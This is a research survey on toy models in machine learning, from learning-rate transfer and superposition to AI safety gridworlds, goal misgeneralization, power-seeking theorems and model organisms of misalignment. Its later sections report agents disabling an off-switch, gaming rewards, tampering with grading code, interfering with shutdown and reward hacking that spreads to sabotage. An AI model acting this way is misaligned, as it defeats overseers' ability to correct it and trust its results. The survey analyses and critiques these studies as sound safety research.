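*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) questions μP's explanation of learning rate transfer. The theory assumes that an update lines up with a layer's inputs better than the layer's weights do, by a factor that grows as the square root of the width. The same percentage change in the weights would then alter a wide layer's output more, so μP makes the percentage changes smaller in wide networks. But in language models with up to a billion weights, this factor fell to about one soon after training began, regardless of width. From then on, wide and narrow networks needed equal percentage changes.

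When a network is trained with weight decay, the growth of the weights from updates eventually comes into balance with the decay. Each update then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. In a network 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16, which would reduce this fraction to a quarter. The learning rate transfers well only if the developer also multiplies λ by 16, which keeps the fraction the same.

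On this account, μP's smaller steps are useful mainly at the start of training. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace them with a stronger warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually. The theory of the infinite-width toy model predicted the right result, but its explanation holds only briefly. The assumption behind that explanation fails when the batch is large compared with the width, which is common in practice but impossible at infinite width.

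### Depth, batch size and training length

The theory behind μP covers only width. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that settings also carried over roughly to other depths, batch sizes and training lengths, but mostly in small tests. Later work found that these changes need rules of their own. *Don't be lazy* (2025) reports that some scalings fail when depth changes and proposes one that works. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues found that the best learning rate changes with batch size and training length unless one corrects for both. Their rule multiplies the learning rate by √(B/D), where B and D are the factors by which the batch size and the number of training tokens grow. Training on four times the tokens at the same batch size therefore halves the learning rate. With such rules, they carried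 settings from a model with 50 million weights to a run that used about 600 times the compute.

*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that settings tuned with μP on a 12-layer CIFAR network led to underfitting when copied to a much deeper ImageNet network. The paper suggests that the update steps were too large for the deep part of the network. That is plausible, but the dataset changed along with the depth, and the experiment did not correct for batch size. Training the deeper network on CIFAR first would have tested the effect of depth separately.

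### Reproducing the instabilities of large transformers

Teams that train large transformers sometimes see the loss diverge under settings that worked at smaller sizes. Studying such failures at full size is expensive. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two of these failures in small transformers by raising the learning rate.

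The first instability occurs when attention scores grow too large. Attention turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so a token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. With very large scores, each position attends to a single token, and training fails. Engineers had seen this in an image model with 22 billion parameters and solved it by normalizing the vectors used to compute the scores. In the second instability, the scores for possible next tokens drift towards very negative values. A small penalty on (log Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentials of those scores, fixes this. Wortsman and colleagues saw the drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters.

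Both remedies came from large models and also worked in the small ones. Large attention scores also accompanied the failure at both scales, in two models that differed in size by a factor of about a thousand. To test whether the large scores caused the failure, Wortsman and colleagues forced them to chosen maximum values in a model with 10 million weights. The loss got worse at a maximum of around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no transformer layers.

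Wortsman and colleagues then used small models to predict how a larger one would behave. Every run whose attention scores had passed 10,000 had diverged, so they fitted a curve of the maximum score against model size. The curve predicted that a model with 4.8 billion weights would also pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01 without the normalization. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its maximum score was close to the predicted value. This is better evidence than the matching remedies, because the prediction was made before the larger model was trained and could have been wrong.

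The other result concerns ε, a constant that Adam adds to √v to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and in the largest runs they approached the default ε of 10⁻⁸. When √v equals ε, the update is half its intended size. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of the model with 4.8 billion weights. That run used a learning rate of 0.3, far above normal, so the gain in ordinary training may be smaller.

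A high learning rate does not reproduce every effect of size. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence and left out sudden spikes in the loss. They also found that adding depth increased sensitivity to the learning rate faster than adding width did, so proxies that varied only in width would understate the risk. μP kept the best learning rate stable in their models but did not remove the need to normalize attention at high rates.

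### Looking for superposition in language models

To look for superposition (more stored features than dimensions) in a language model, researchers first need a list of candidate features. They usually get one from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's activations h with a longer list of numbers a, most of them zero:

a = ReLU(Eh + b)

h′ = Da + c

Training adjusts the tables E and D and the constants b and c to minimize |h − h′|² + λ Σ aᵢ. The second term favors short descriptions. Each column of D is a candidate feature. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues used this approach on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

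Moving from the superposition toy to a one-layer transformer changes nearly everything at once, including the data, the training objective and how features are measured. In the toy, researchers could read the feature directions from the weights and compare them with features they had invented. In a language model, they rely on a sparse autoencoder to find the directions, and its penalty favours sparse descriptions whether or not the model stores information that way. As a control, they can apply the same method to a network with random weights. They can also turn a feature up by hand and see whether the model's output changes as expected. If it does, the direction affects the output, but the model may not pack its features together for the same reason the toy did.

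The move from a one-layer model to a commercial one has the same problem with ground truth, and it is harder to check whether the autoencoder has missed anything in the commercial model.

### From superposition to scaling

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore use a toy model to predict how fast loss falls as width grows, then test the prediction in language models. Suppose a network of width m gives every feature its own direction, with many more features than dimensions. When one feature is active, each other output receives an error equal to the overlap between its direction and the active feature's. The squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to one, so if the directions are spread evenly in space, the squared overlap averages 1/m. The loss should therefore halve when the width doubles.

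In toy networks with 10,240 features and strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. Several rival models of scaling, by contrast, need a power law in the data. When superposition was weak, the toy network ignored the rarer features, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did.

Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the model's last table of weights, which turns activations into scores for the next token. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the loss with

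L = C/m^α + L₀

where L₀ covers whatever does not depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language. The fit gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, and figures from another family of models, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are near the predicted value of 1, though lower by about twice the stated uncertainty.

I find the overlaps the weaker of the two results, since a table of random vectors would also have squared overlaps that average 1/m. The exponent for the loss is more informative, but the larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider, and the toy has no transformer layers. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that the losses due to width and depth fall at similar rates because developers balance the two, and they expect depth to matter more above 70 billion weights. Varying the width at a fixed depth would test this directly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026)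 similarly objects that measurements on the last table of weights cannot show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

Liu, Liu and Gore also don't explain why language models reach strong superposition without the kind of term they used to get it reliably in the toy model. That term, which replaced weight decay, pushes each feature's vector towards length one.

The 1/m law can fail even in the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) varies the width m and finds that the loss falls as 1/m only above a critical width, where every feature has a direction. Below that width, some features get no direction and the loss depends only weakly on m. Applying the law to a language model therefore requires showing that the model is above its own critical width, which is difficult without knowing how many features the model has.

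### When there is no path

Some differences between toy and target have no intermediate values. For example, a model can't have between one and two layers, and induction heads normally need two. Olsson and colleagues modified the attention keys so that one-layer models could form induction heads, but such a substitute is not always available.

A measurement can also lose its meaning as the setting becomes more realistic, as the delay in grokking does when the number of passes through the data falls to one. In other cases, there is a workable series of steps from the toy to the target model, but only the company that owns the target can afford the last ones.

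Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of realistic deep learning will fail in many small, handcrafted cases. If they are right, some toy models work by different rules than large networks, and adding realistic features to them would eventually replace their mechanisms with others.

Without intermediate steps between the toy and the target, researchers cannot find out which feature causes a mismatch between them, and a match may be a coincidence. The toy can still serve as a counterexample or a how-possibly explanation, since neither requires those steps. A claim about what happens in the target must then be tested directly in the target, preferably with a prediction as specific as the one that the model with 4.8 billion weights would diverge.

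## Gridworlds and toy environments as evidence about AI alignment

Most of the toy models discussed so far concern how networks learn. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, also use toy models to study how a system behaves after training. Many of these models involve reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward.

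A gridworld is a very small toy environment laid out like a chessboard. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of them on boards of at most ten by ten cells, where the agent moves one cell at a time. Each environment has a reward, which the agent receives during training, and a hidden performance function, which scores what the designers actually want. Researchers can compare the two scores to measure how far the agent's behaviour departs from what the designers want. They cannot measure this exactly outside a toy environment, because nobody can write down everything they want from a system.

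### The off-switch environment

In one of these gridworlds, the agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal cell:

1. Every move costs 1 point. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 100 moves.
2. The direct route passes through an interruption cell. Half the time, the agent gets stuck there until the episode ends and keeps losing a point per move.
3. A button away from the direct route disables the interruption.

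The interruption stands for a person switching the agent off, so the designers want the agent to leave the button alone. The performance function is the same as the reward but counts only uninterrupted episodes, so the performance score drops when the agent detours to the button but not when it is interrupted.

The reward favours the button. If the direct route takes n moves and the detour adds k, the expected rewards are

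direct route: ½(50 − n) + ½(−100) = −25 − n/2

with the button: 50 − n − k

Pressing the button is worthwhile whenever k is less than 75 − n/2. If the direct route takes 10 moves, a detour of up to 69 extra moves is worthwhile.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each of 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, which made a difference of only 4 points in their plots. Rainbow did not, because it estimates how good each move would be if the agent could act freely. The researchers changed their code slightly so that when an interruption replaced the agent's chosen move (left) with another (up), the software recorded up, and the interruption did not count against moving left. Whether the agent learned to avoid interruption therefore depended partly on how the software recorded its moves.

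In four other environments, both algorithms earned high rewards but low performance scores. In one, the reward is the number of tomato plants that look watered, and stepping into a bucket makes them all look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

In other failures, the agents lost the ability to do the task. When the researchers moved a bridge over a lake of lava by one cell after training, the agents ran straight into the lava or kept bumping into a wall. An agent that keeps its abilities but uses them for the wrong goal is a different and potentially more dangerous problem.

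### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization occurs when two goals earn the same reward in training and the agent then competently pursues the wrong one in situations where they require different behavior. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, on 100,000 randomly generated levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward.

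When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They report how often this happened only in a graph. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with a different scoring method and give exact figures for 50,000 test levels:

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
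| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| New method, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% |
| New method, after a person chose the right goal | 71.70% |

The standard agent's 59 percent is only slightly higher than the figure in the first row. Many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end, and the trained agent may have collected more of them only because it was better at surviving. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The new method is a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, a company where some of the researchers work. It compares the training levels with unrewarded test levels and generates two goals that fit the training data. Armstrong and colleagues say this shows the problem is solvable, but their best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

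Langosco and colleagues also found that more varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, and more randomization helped further. The amount of variation needed differs between environments. In a maze game, they trained an agent to find cheese placed somewhere within a region in the upper right corner. Enlarging the region improved the results, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

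The researchers also tested which wrong goal the CoinRun agent had learned. In training, the coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to its predictions. Two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is too simple to say that the agent had one wrong goal.

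### The power-seeking theorems

The off-switch environment shows that one reward makes it worthwhile for an agent to avoid being switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that the same is true of most rewards in many environments. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe. A reward function R gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

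They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, V is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. The first factor keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

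The main illustration of the theorems is a small diagram of states rather than a gridworld. The agent starts by going left or right, and the states on the right include a copy of everything on the left plus further options. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right better. So across all the ways of reassigning a reward function's values to the states, going right is optimal in at least as many cases as going left. This is what "most" means in the theorems.

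In an invented example, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can shut down or settle in one of two rooms. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown is worth 3 in two of the six possible orders, so avoiding it is optimal in the other four. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single final state and staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open.

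The theorems do not imply that gaining power is always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Trained agents are not optimal policies

Developers do not pick reward functions at random, so counting all the reassignments equally may be a poor guide to the rewards they actually use. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

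A more serious objection is that training does not produce optimal policies. The coin agent was rewarded for coins, and an optimal policy would have turned back to get them, but the trained agent did not. A theorem about the optimal policy for a reward therefore need not describe an agent trained on that reward.

Turner now agrees with much of this criticism. He thinks his paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to obtain, and that its focus on optimal policies was misleading. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan towards their own goals.

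A sequel, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that a decision-making process be retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it to different outcomes. If more outcomes are available with power than without it, most settings will direct the process towards outcomes that need power. This covers many imperfect decision-makers, such as one that picks the best of a few random plans. But applying the result to trained agents still requires a further assumption. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", and the coin experiment calls into question whether they do.

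Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help an AI system achieve most goals, it does not follow that the system would seek power by any means, let alone enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The definition of power used in the theorems does not show that an AI system would go that far, since it measures how many options an agent has and not what happens to anyone else.

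### Whether the designers built the failure in

Critics of these experiments say that the designer builds in a flaw and then reports that the agent exploited it. Defenders reply that the experiments were only meant as existence proofs. Both are right about the tomato environment. Staying in the bucket earns the maximum reward, so any sufficiently good reward maximizer will do it, and the designers could have predicted this without training anything. Leike and colleagues write that such failures are "to be expected", and ask how an agent could tell the bucket from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler. The environment is more useful for testing proposed remedies, though a remedy that passes might not work elsewhere.

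The objection is weaker for the off-switch environment, where the reward favoured pressing the button but only one of the two algorithms learned to do so. It is weaker still for the coin, because the ambiguity was part of an ordinary benchmark. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels, and it placed the coin at the far right of every level. Langosco and colleagues exposed the ambiguity by changing the test. They also could not have worked out beforehand which goal the agent would learn. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

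*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert it could follow. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting. They had to choose a misleading partner to produce this failure, but the agent's tendency to follow came from training intended for another purpose.

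Together, these cases prove that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They also give a plausible explanation of how this could happen in larger systems, whose training data probably contain many similar ambiguities. But they can't show how often large systems learn wrong goals, or how harmful those goals would be. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that whether an agent learns the wrong goal depends heavily on its training. In one of their gridworlds, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but one trained on 100-step episodes did not.

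Thorstad argues that broad training makes such mistakes less likely in language models. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent on a long task.

### Tests on language-model agents

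Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on language-model agents, with a simulated computer system in place of the grid. In some of these tests, agents tampered with the code that scored their work or interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had broken into real organizations' computer systems during security evaluations. Gridworlds are therefore no longer needed to show that capable, broadly trained systems can act against their developers' intentions. However, these incidents fall far short of the disempowerment of humanity that Thorstad discusses.

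It is much harder to say why a language-model agent behaves this way. It may have learned to pursue high scores, misunderstood its instructions, or imitated something in its training text. The coin experiment suggests a way to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could train several copies of a model on programming tasks, rewarding only real solutions, and vary the share of tasks in which a program can pass the automatic tests without solving the problem. If a small share of such tasks greatly reduced tampering in new settings, the agent had probably learned the wrong goal because its earlier training did not distinguish that goal from the right one.

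## Language models trained to show a chosen fault

In the programming experiment proposed at the end of the last section, a language model would pick up a fault as a side effect of training. Alignment researchers often train a fault into a model deliberately and call the result a model organism. Evan Hubinger and three colleagues argued for building such models in 2023, in Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They worried most about failures in which AI systems deceive the people who train or supervise them. Nobody had a strong example to study, so they proposed building the components of such failures one at a time.

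A model with a known fault has two main uses. Researchers can vary the training to learn what causes the fault, or they can test whether a safety technique finds or removes a fault that they know is there. Hubinger and colleagues describe four levels of realism:

1. The model can show the behaviour if someone trains or instructs it to.
2. The behaviour appears in a training setup chosen to make it likely.
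3. The behaviour appears in ordinary training.
4. The behaviour appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it.

A model at the first level shows only that the fault is possible, while one at the fourth is evidence about how likely the fault is in practice. Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving the model a lot of help at first, which they call "spoonfeeding", and then reducing it. The help a model still needs gives a rough idea of how far ordinary models are from having the fault.

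### Three types and a rival classification

Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, sorts these models by what researchers want to learn from them.

| Type | How researchers make it | What they hope to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | They make the fault as hard as possible to find or remove | A technique that works here will also work on real faults |
| Natural | They make a plausible change to an ordinary training process | Training of this kind can produce the fault |
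| Constructed | They train directly for the fault, by whatever method works | A real system with the fault would behave similarly |

A password-locked model shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. It is a worst-case test for methods of uncovering hidden abilities. Models trained to treat false claims about their situation as true are artificial, since no developer would train a product that way.

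The worst-case inference is valid only if the model organism is harder to deal with than the real fault. One reader objected that researchers can only hope this is true, and that a model organism can show that a failure exists but can never rule one out. Ward answered that researchers need good reasons to think their case is the harder one. For constructed models, he recommends training them by several independent methods, a form of robustness analysis. Other readers found the worst-case and constructed types hard to tell apart, because researchers train directly for the fault in both. The same model can serve both purposes, so the types are better suited to classifying inferences than models.

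A rival proposal from 2026 follows biology more closely, reserving "model organism" for models that have been through a real developer's training, such as Google's Gemma series. A "knockout" is a model whose developers left out part of the usual training, much as geneticists disable a gene. One example is a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. A "trait model" is one that researchers have deliberately given a trait, like a strain of mice bred to develop tumours. Those mice often get cancer while young and otherwise healthy, unlike most human patients, so a treatment that cures them may fail in people. Ward would count knockouts as natural model organisms.

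The term "trait model" is a useful reminder that the argument from common ancestry does not cover the fault itself. The researcher adds the fault after the original model's training, so shared ancestry gives no reason to think that the fault works the same way in a system that acquired it differently.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known natural example by accident. In 2025, they fine-tuned language models on programming answers that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then behaved in toxic ways on general prompts unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect did not occur after training on secure code. It also did not occur when the insecure code was presented as educational, which shows that insecure code alone is not enough to cause it.

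Only 67 percent of the original models' answers were coherent, which made the models hard to study, because a model that often produces nonsense may simply be damaged. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues raised coherence to 99 percent by training models on new datasets of narrowly harmful answers, such as bad medical advice. They also produced emergent misalignment in models with 0.5 billion weights, where earlier work had used 32 billion, and found it in three families of models.

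One of their versions needed only a very small change to the network, called a rank-1 adapter. It leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds the product of one column of numbers, a, and one row, bᵀ:

W → W + abᵀ

For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training then adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. That makes it much easier to work out what the training changed.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, asked which prompts the training affects. They took the original model's activations h on a test prompt and compared them with c, the average activations on the fine-tuning prompts, using the distance

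1 − (h·c) / (|h| |c|)

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the fine-tuning data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker, because the reported figures use scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and come from the layer that gave the best result. Closeness to the fine-tuning data predicts where the fault will appear, but it doesn't explain why the model learned something harmful.

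Li and colleagues also found that rewriting the same training content in another format, for example turning medical advice into code, reduced the effect by 52.5 percent on average. Earlier work had suggested that models trained on different harmful datasets all acquire nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations. In one model, however, they found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code, on a scale where 1 means identical. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The datasets that gave similar directions all consisted of people asking for advice, so they were not independent tests.

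### What narrow training leaves behind

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, including models with emergent misalignment and models trained on false facts. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 texts unrelated to its finetuning, averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens, and translated this difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary".

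An AI agent used these results to guess what each model had been trained to do. With up to five prompts to test its guesses, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91 percent of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation differences managed 39 percent. Ordinary training for conversation left little or no trace of this kind. A technique that succeeds on these model organisms may therefore be detecting the narrow training rather than the fault, and could find nothing in a commercial model with the same fault.

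Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, since every fine-tuning example is about the same subject. When they replaced the activations along the difference direction with the original model's, the fine-tuned models predicted the fine-tuning text less well, and two of the three tested predicted ordinary text better. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces, though one model then learned the false facts less well.

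In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 models from two small language models with about a billion weights each. The traits were harmless: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. Six of the seven methods trained a finished model on example conversations, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh altered some of the answer pairs used in the original training of OLMo, a model with public training data.

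A stronger trait is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each trait showed it about equally often. Nearly all came within six percentage points of the reference version. Four methods of reading the trait from the model's activations still gave very different results for different versions. A training method that made one trait easy to read could make another hard to read. The versions made by altering the model's original training were usually among the hardest to read.

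They then trained further models on the first models' answers. When the trait was equally strong in both groups, an automated investigator identified it in 16.3 percent of cases for these new models and 41.1 percent for the directly trained ones. Reordering the training data made little difference, but they tested this only on the cake models, whose trait was generally hard to read anyway.

Mixing in unrelated data was also less effective than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using one reading method, it made the trait harder to read in two, made it easier to read in two and had little effect in four. Part of the improvement in the earlier study may have come from a weaker trait. Szablewski and colleagues excluded this effect from their own comparisons by matching the trait's strength. The two studies also relied partly on different reading methods, so the disagreement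 is not settled.

These results undermine the worst-case inference for many existing model organisms, because standard training methods can make a fault unusually easy to detect. A technique's success on such a model is weak evidence that it will work on harder cases, but its failure is more informative, because a technique that misses an easy fault will probably miss a harder one too.

### Damage unrelated to the fault

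*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, compared existing model organisms with the models they came from. Almost all the model organisms scored much lower on the coherence of their preferences. Most did well on a general knowledge test, but they followed instructions less reliably. Some also repeated their training material without being asked. In one group, 15.2 percent of 18,584 completions mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents. The researchers judged 41 percent of 300 such completions to be unrelated to the prompt.

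Readers disputed how serious this was. One thought the preference score might point to something real but found the other evidence weak. A model trained to be poetic, for example, should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. Some models stopped using their reasoning format properly, but one of their developers said the team had trained them without reasoning, in a new format. The leaked training text is harder to excuse when researchers use the models to test methods of finding hidden faults, because it reveals the fault they are trying to find.

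Arcadia Alignment distinguishes severity, which is how strongly a model shows the fault, from realism. Severe faults are useful for testing remedies, and realistic ones for understanding how a fault arises and what accompanies it. Realism applies to both the training process and the resulting model, since a plausible process can still produce a model that no developer would release.

### The unexplained neutral sentence

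de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether lessons about fine-tuning carry over between these three kinds of research. One lesson came from alignment training: a behaviour generalizes better if the training data also state the reason for it.

In one study, the toy behaviour was putting the final answer in a box. The researchers fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on mathematics problems with boxed answers, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. In some versions, every training answer included an extra sentence.

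| Training answers | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, but with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| With a neutral sentence saying that the question is one of a larger set | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence never mentions boxes, yet it produced about 62 percent of the gain that came from stating the reason. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5 and 62.5 percent, so the content of the reason seems to matter, but a reader who saw only the first two rows would have credited that content with the whole effect. Perhaps the model learned to start its answers with the extra sentence, which then became a cue for boxing. Researchers could check this by preventing the model from writing the sentence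 during the test.

They also applied two lessons from model organisms to alignment training. The first was that fine-tuning a model on answers written by a different model can reduce its ability, measured here on a set of difficult science questions. Mixing in the model's own answers to ordinary questions from the start preserved most of that ability and kept the trained behaviour. Some of the damage that Arcadia Alignment found may have the same cause.

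The second lesson was that later training can erase a behaviour. The researchers took two models that others had trained to behave better in tests of harmful conduct, and continued training them on harmless, unrelated material. At the worst point, one model had lost 88 percent of the improvement, and the other, which had first been trained on documents about the intended behaviour, had lost 39 percent. Each figure comes from a single run. The same problem could mislead someone testing a remedy on a model organism, because if almost any further training removes the fault, a remedy that involves training will seem to work whatever that training contains.

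### Faults that nobody trained in directly

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a fault that arose under conditions closer to ordinary training. Reinforcement learning on a developer's own programming tasks taught their models reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these models later cooperated with malicious goals and took actions resembling sabotage. Nobody had given them examples of sabotage to imitate, so these results are better evidence about real training than results from a model fine-tuned on harmful answers.

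*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the spread from reward hacking to wider misalignment in a simple public environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Training prompts that presented reward hacking as acceptable reduced the spread, but training on documents meant to implant a protective belief did not, even though behavioural tests suggested that the model had acquired the belief. Model organisms that depend on false beliefs may therefore be unreliable, because a model can pass a test for a belief that has little influence on the rest of its behaviour.

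A fault can also enter through the data by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) describes an environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. As with the gridworlds, researchers can score real success separately from reward. Models learned to tamper when just 1 percent of their fine-tuning examples showed it, and later reinforcement learning made tampering more common and spread it to other tasks. This route is more realistic than deliberate training, since developers often fine-tune on answers from other models and could miss a few bad ones.

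### The comparison with ape language

In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use sign language. Herb Terrace then recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see similar mistakes in research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. They criticize this research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and clear theory, and describing models as having intentions without good evidence.

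Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which researchers trained or instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The models did so, but they would also be expected to do so if they were simply following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also discuss a model that receives two conflicting instructions, one of which is to shut down. It sounds alarming if the model sometimes carries on, so they suggest giving it equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as often, the shutdown result shows only that conflicting instructions produce inconsistent behaviour.

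Their criticism is mostly about what models tend to do without special training. It applies less to a model organism used only to test a detection method, since the researchers know the fault is there, but it applies fully when someone uses a deliberately trained fault as evidence that ordinary models will develop it. The original work on emergent misalignment withstands the criticism fairly well because it had two good controls. The popular explanation that the models adopt an "evil persona" is more doubtful. Li and colleagues found that when they prompted a model to play such a persona, its harmful answers did not depend on the distance from the training data.

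### A checklist for judging a study

1. Identify the claim. If it concerns how often a fault will occur, the training has to be something that developers might really use.
2. Find out how much help the model had. Look for prompts, examples or scenarios that suggested the fault or ruled out other ways of completing the task.
3. Look for a control model that had the same amount and format of training without the suspected cause.
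4. Compare the model with its original on unrelated tasks, and read some ordinary answers for leaked training text.
5. If the study compares detection methods across models, check that the fault is equally strong in each. If a method needs the original model for comparison, ask whether anyone would have one in practice.
6. Check whether the result holds for other training methods, data formats and base models.
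7. If the study tests a remedy that involves further training, check that the fault survives the same amount of harmless training.
8. Look for the number of runs, how often the behaviour occurred, and how well any automated judge agrees with people. Then restate the result without words such as "wants" or "pretends", and see whether the conclusion still follows.

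## Deciding between toy models and frontier models as objects of study

A researcher who wants to study a fault can train it into a small language model or look for it in a commercial one. Studying a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, avoids having to draw uncertain conclusions about it from a stand-in. But hardly anyone can retrain a frontier model, and outsiders usually cannot see its weights. Machine learning researchers argued about a version of this choice in 2017, and interpretability researchers, who try to work out what networks compute internally, returned to it in 2025.

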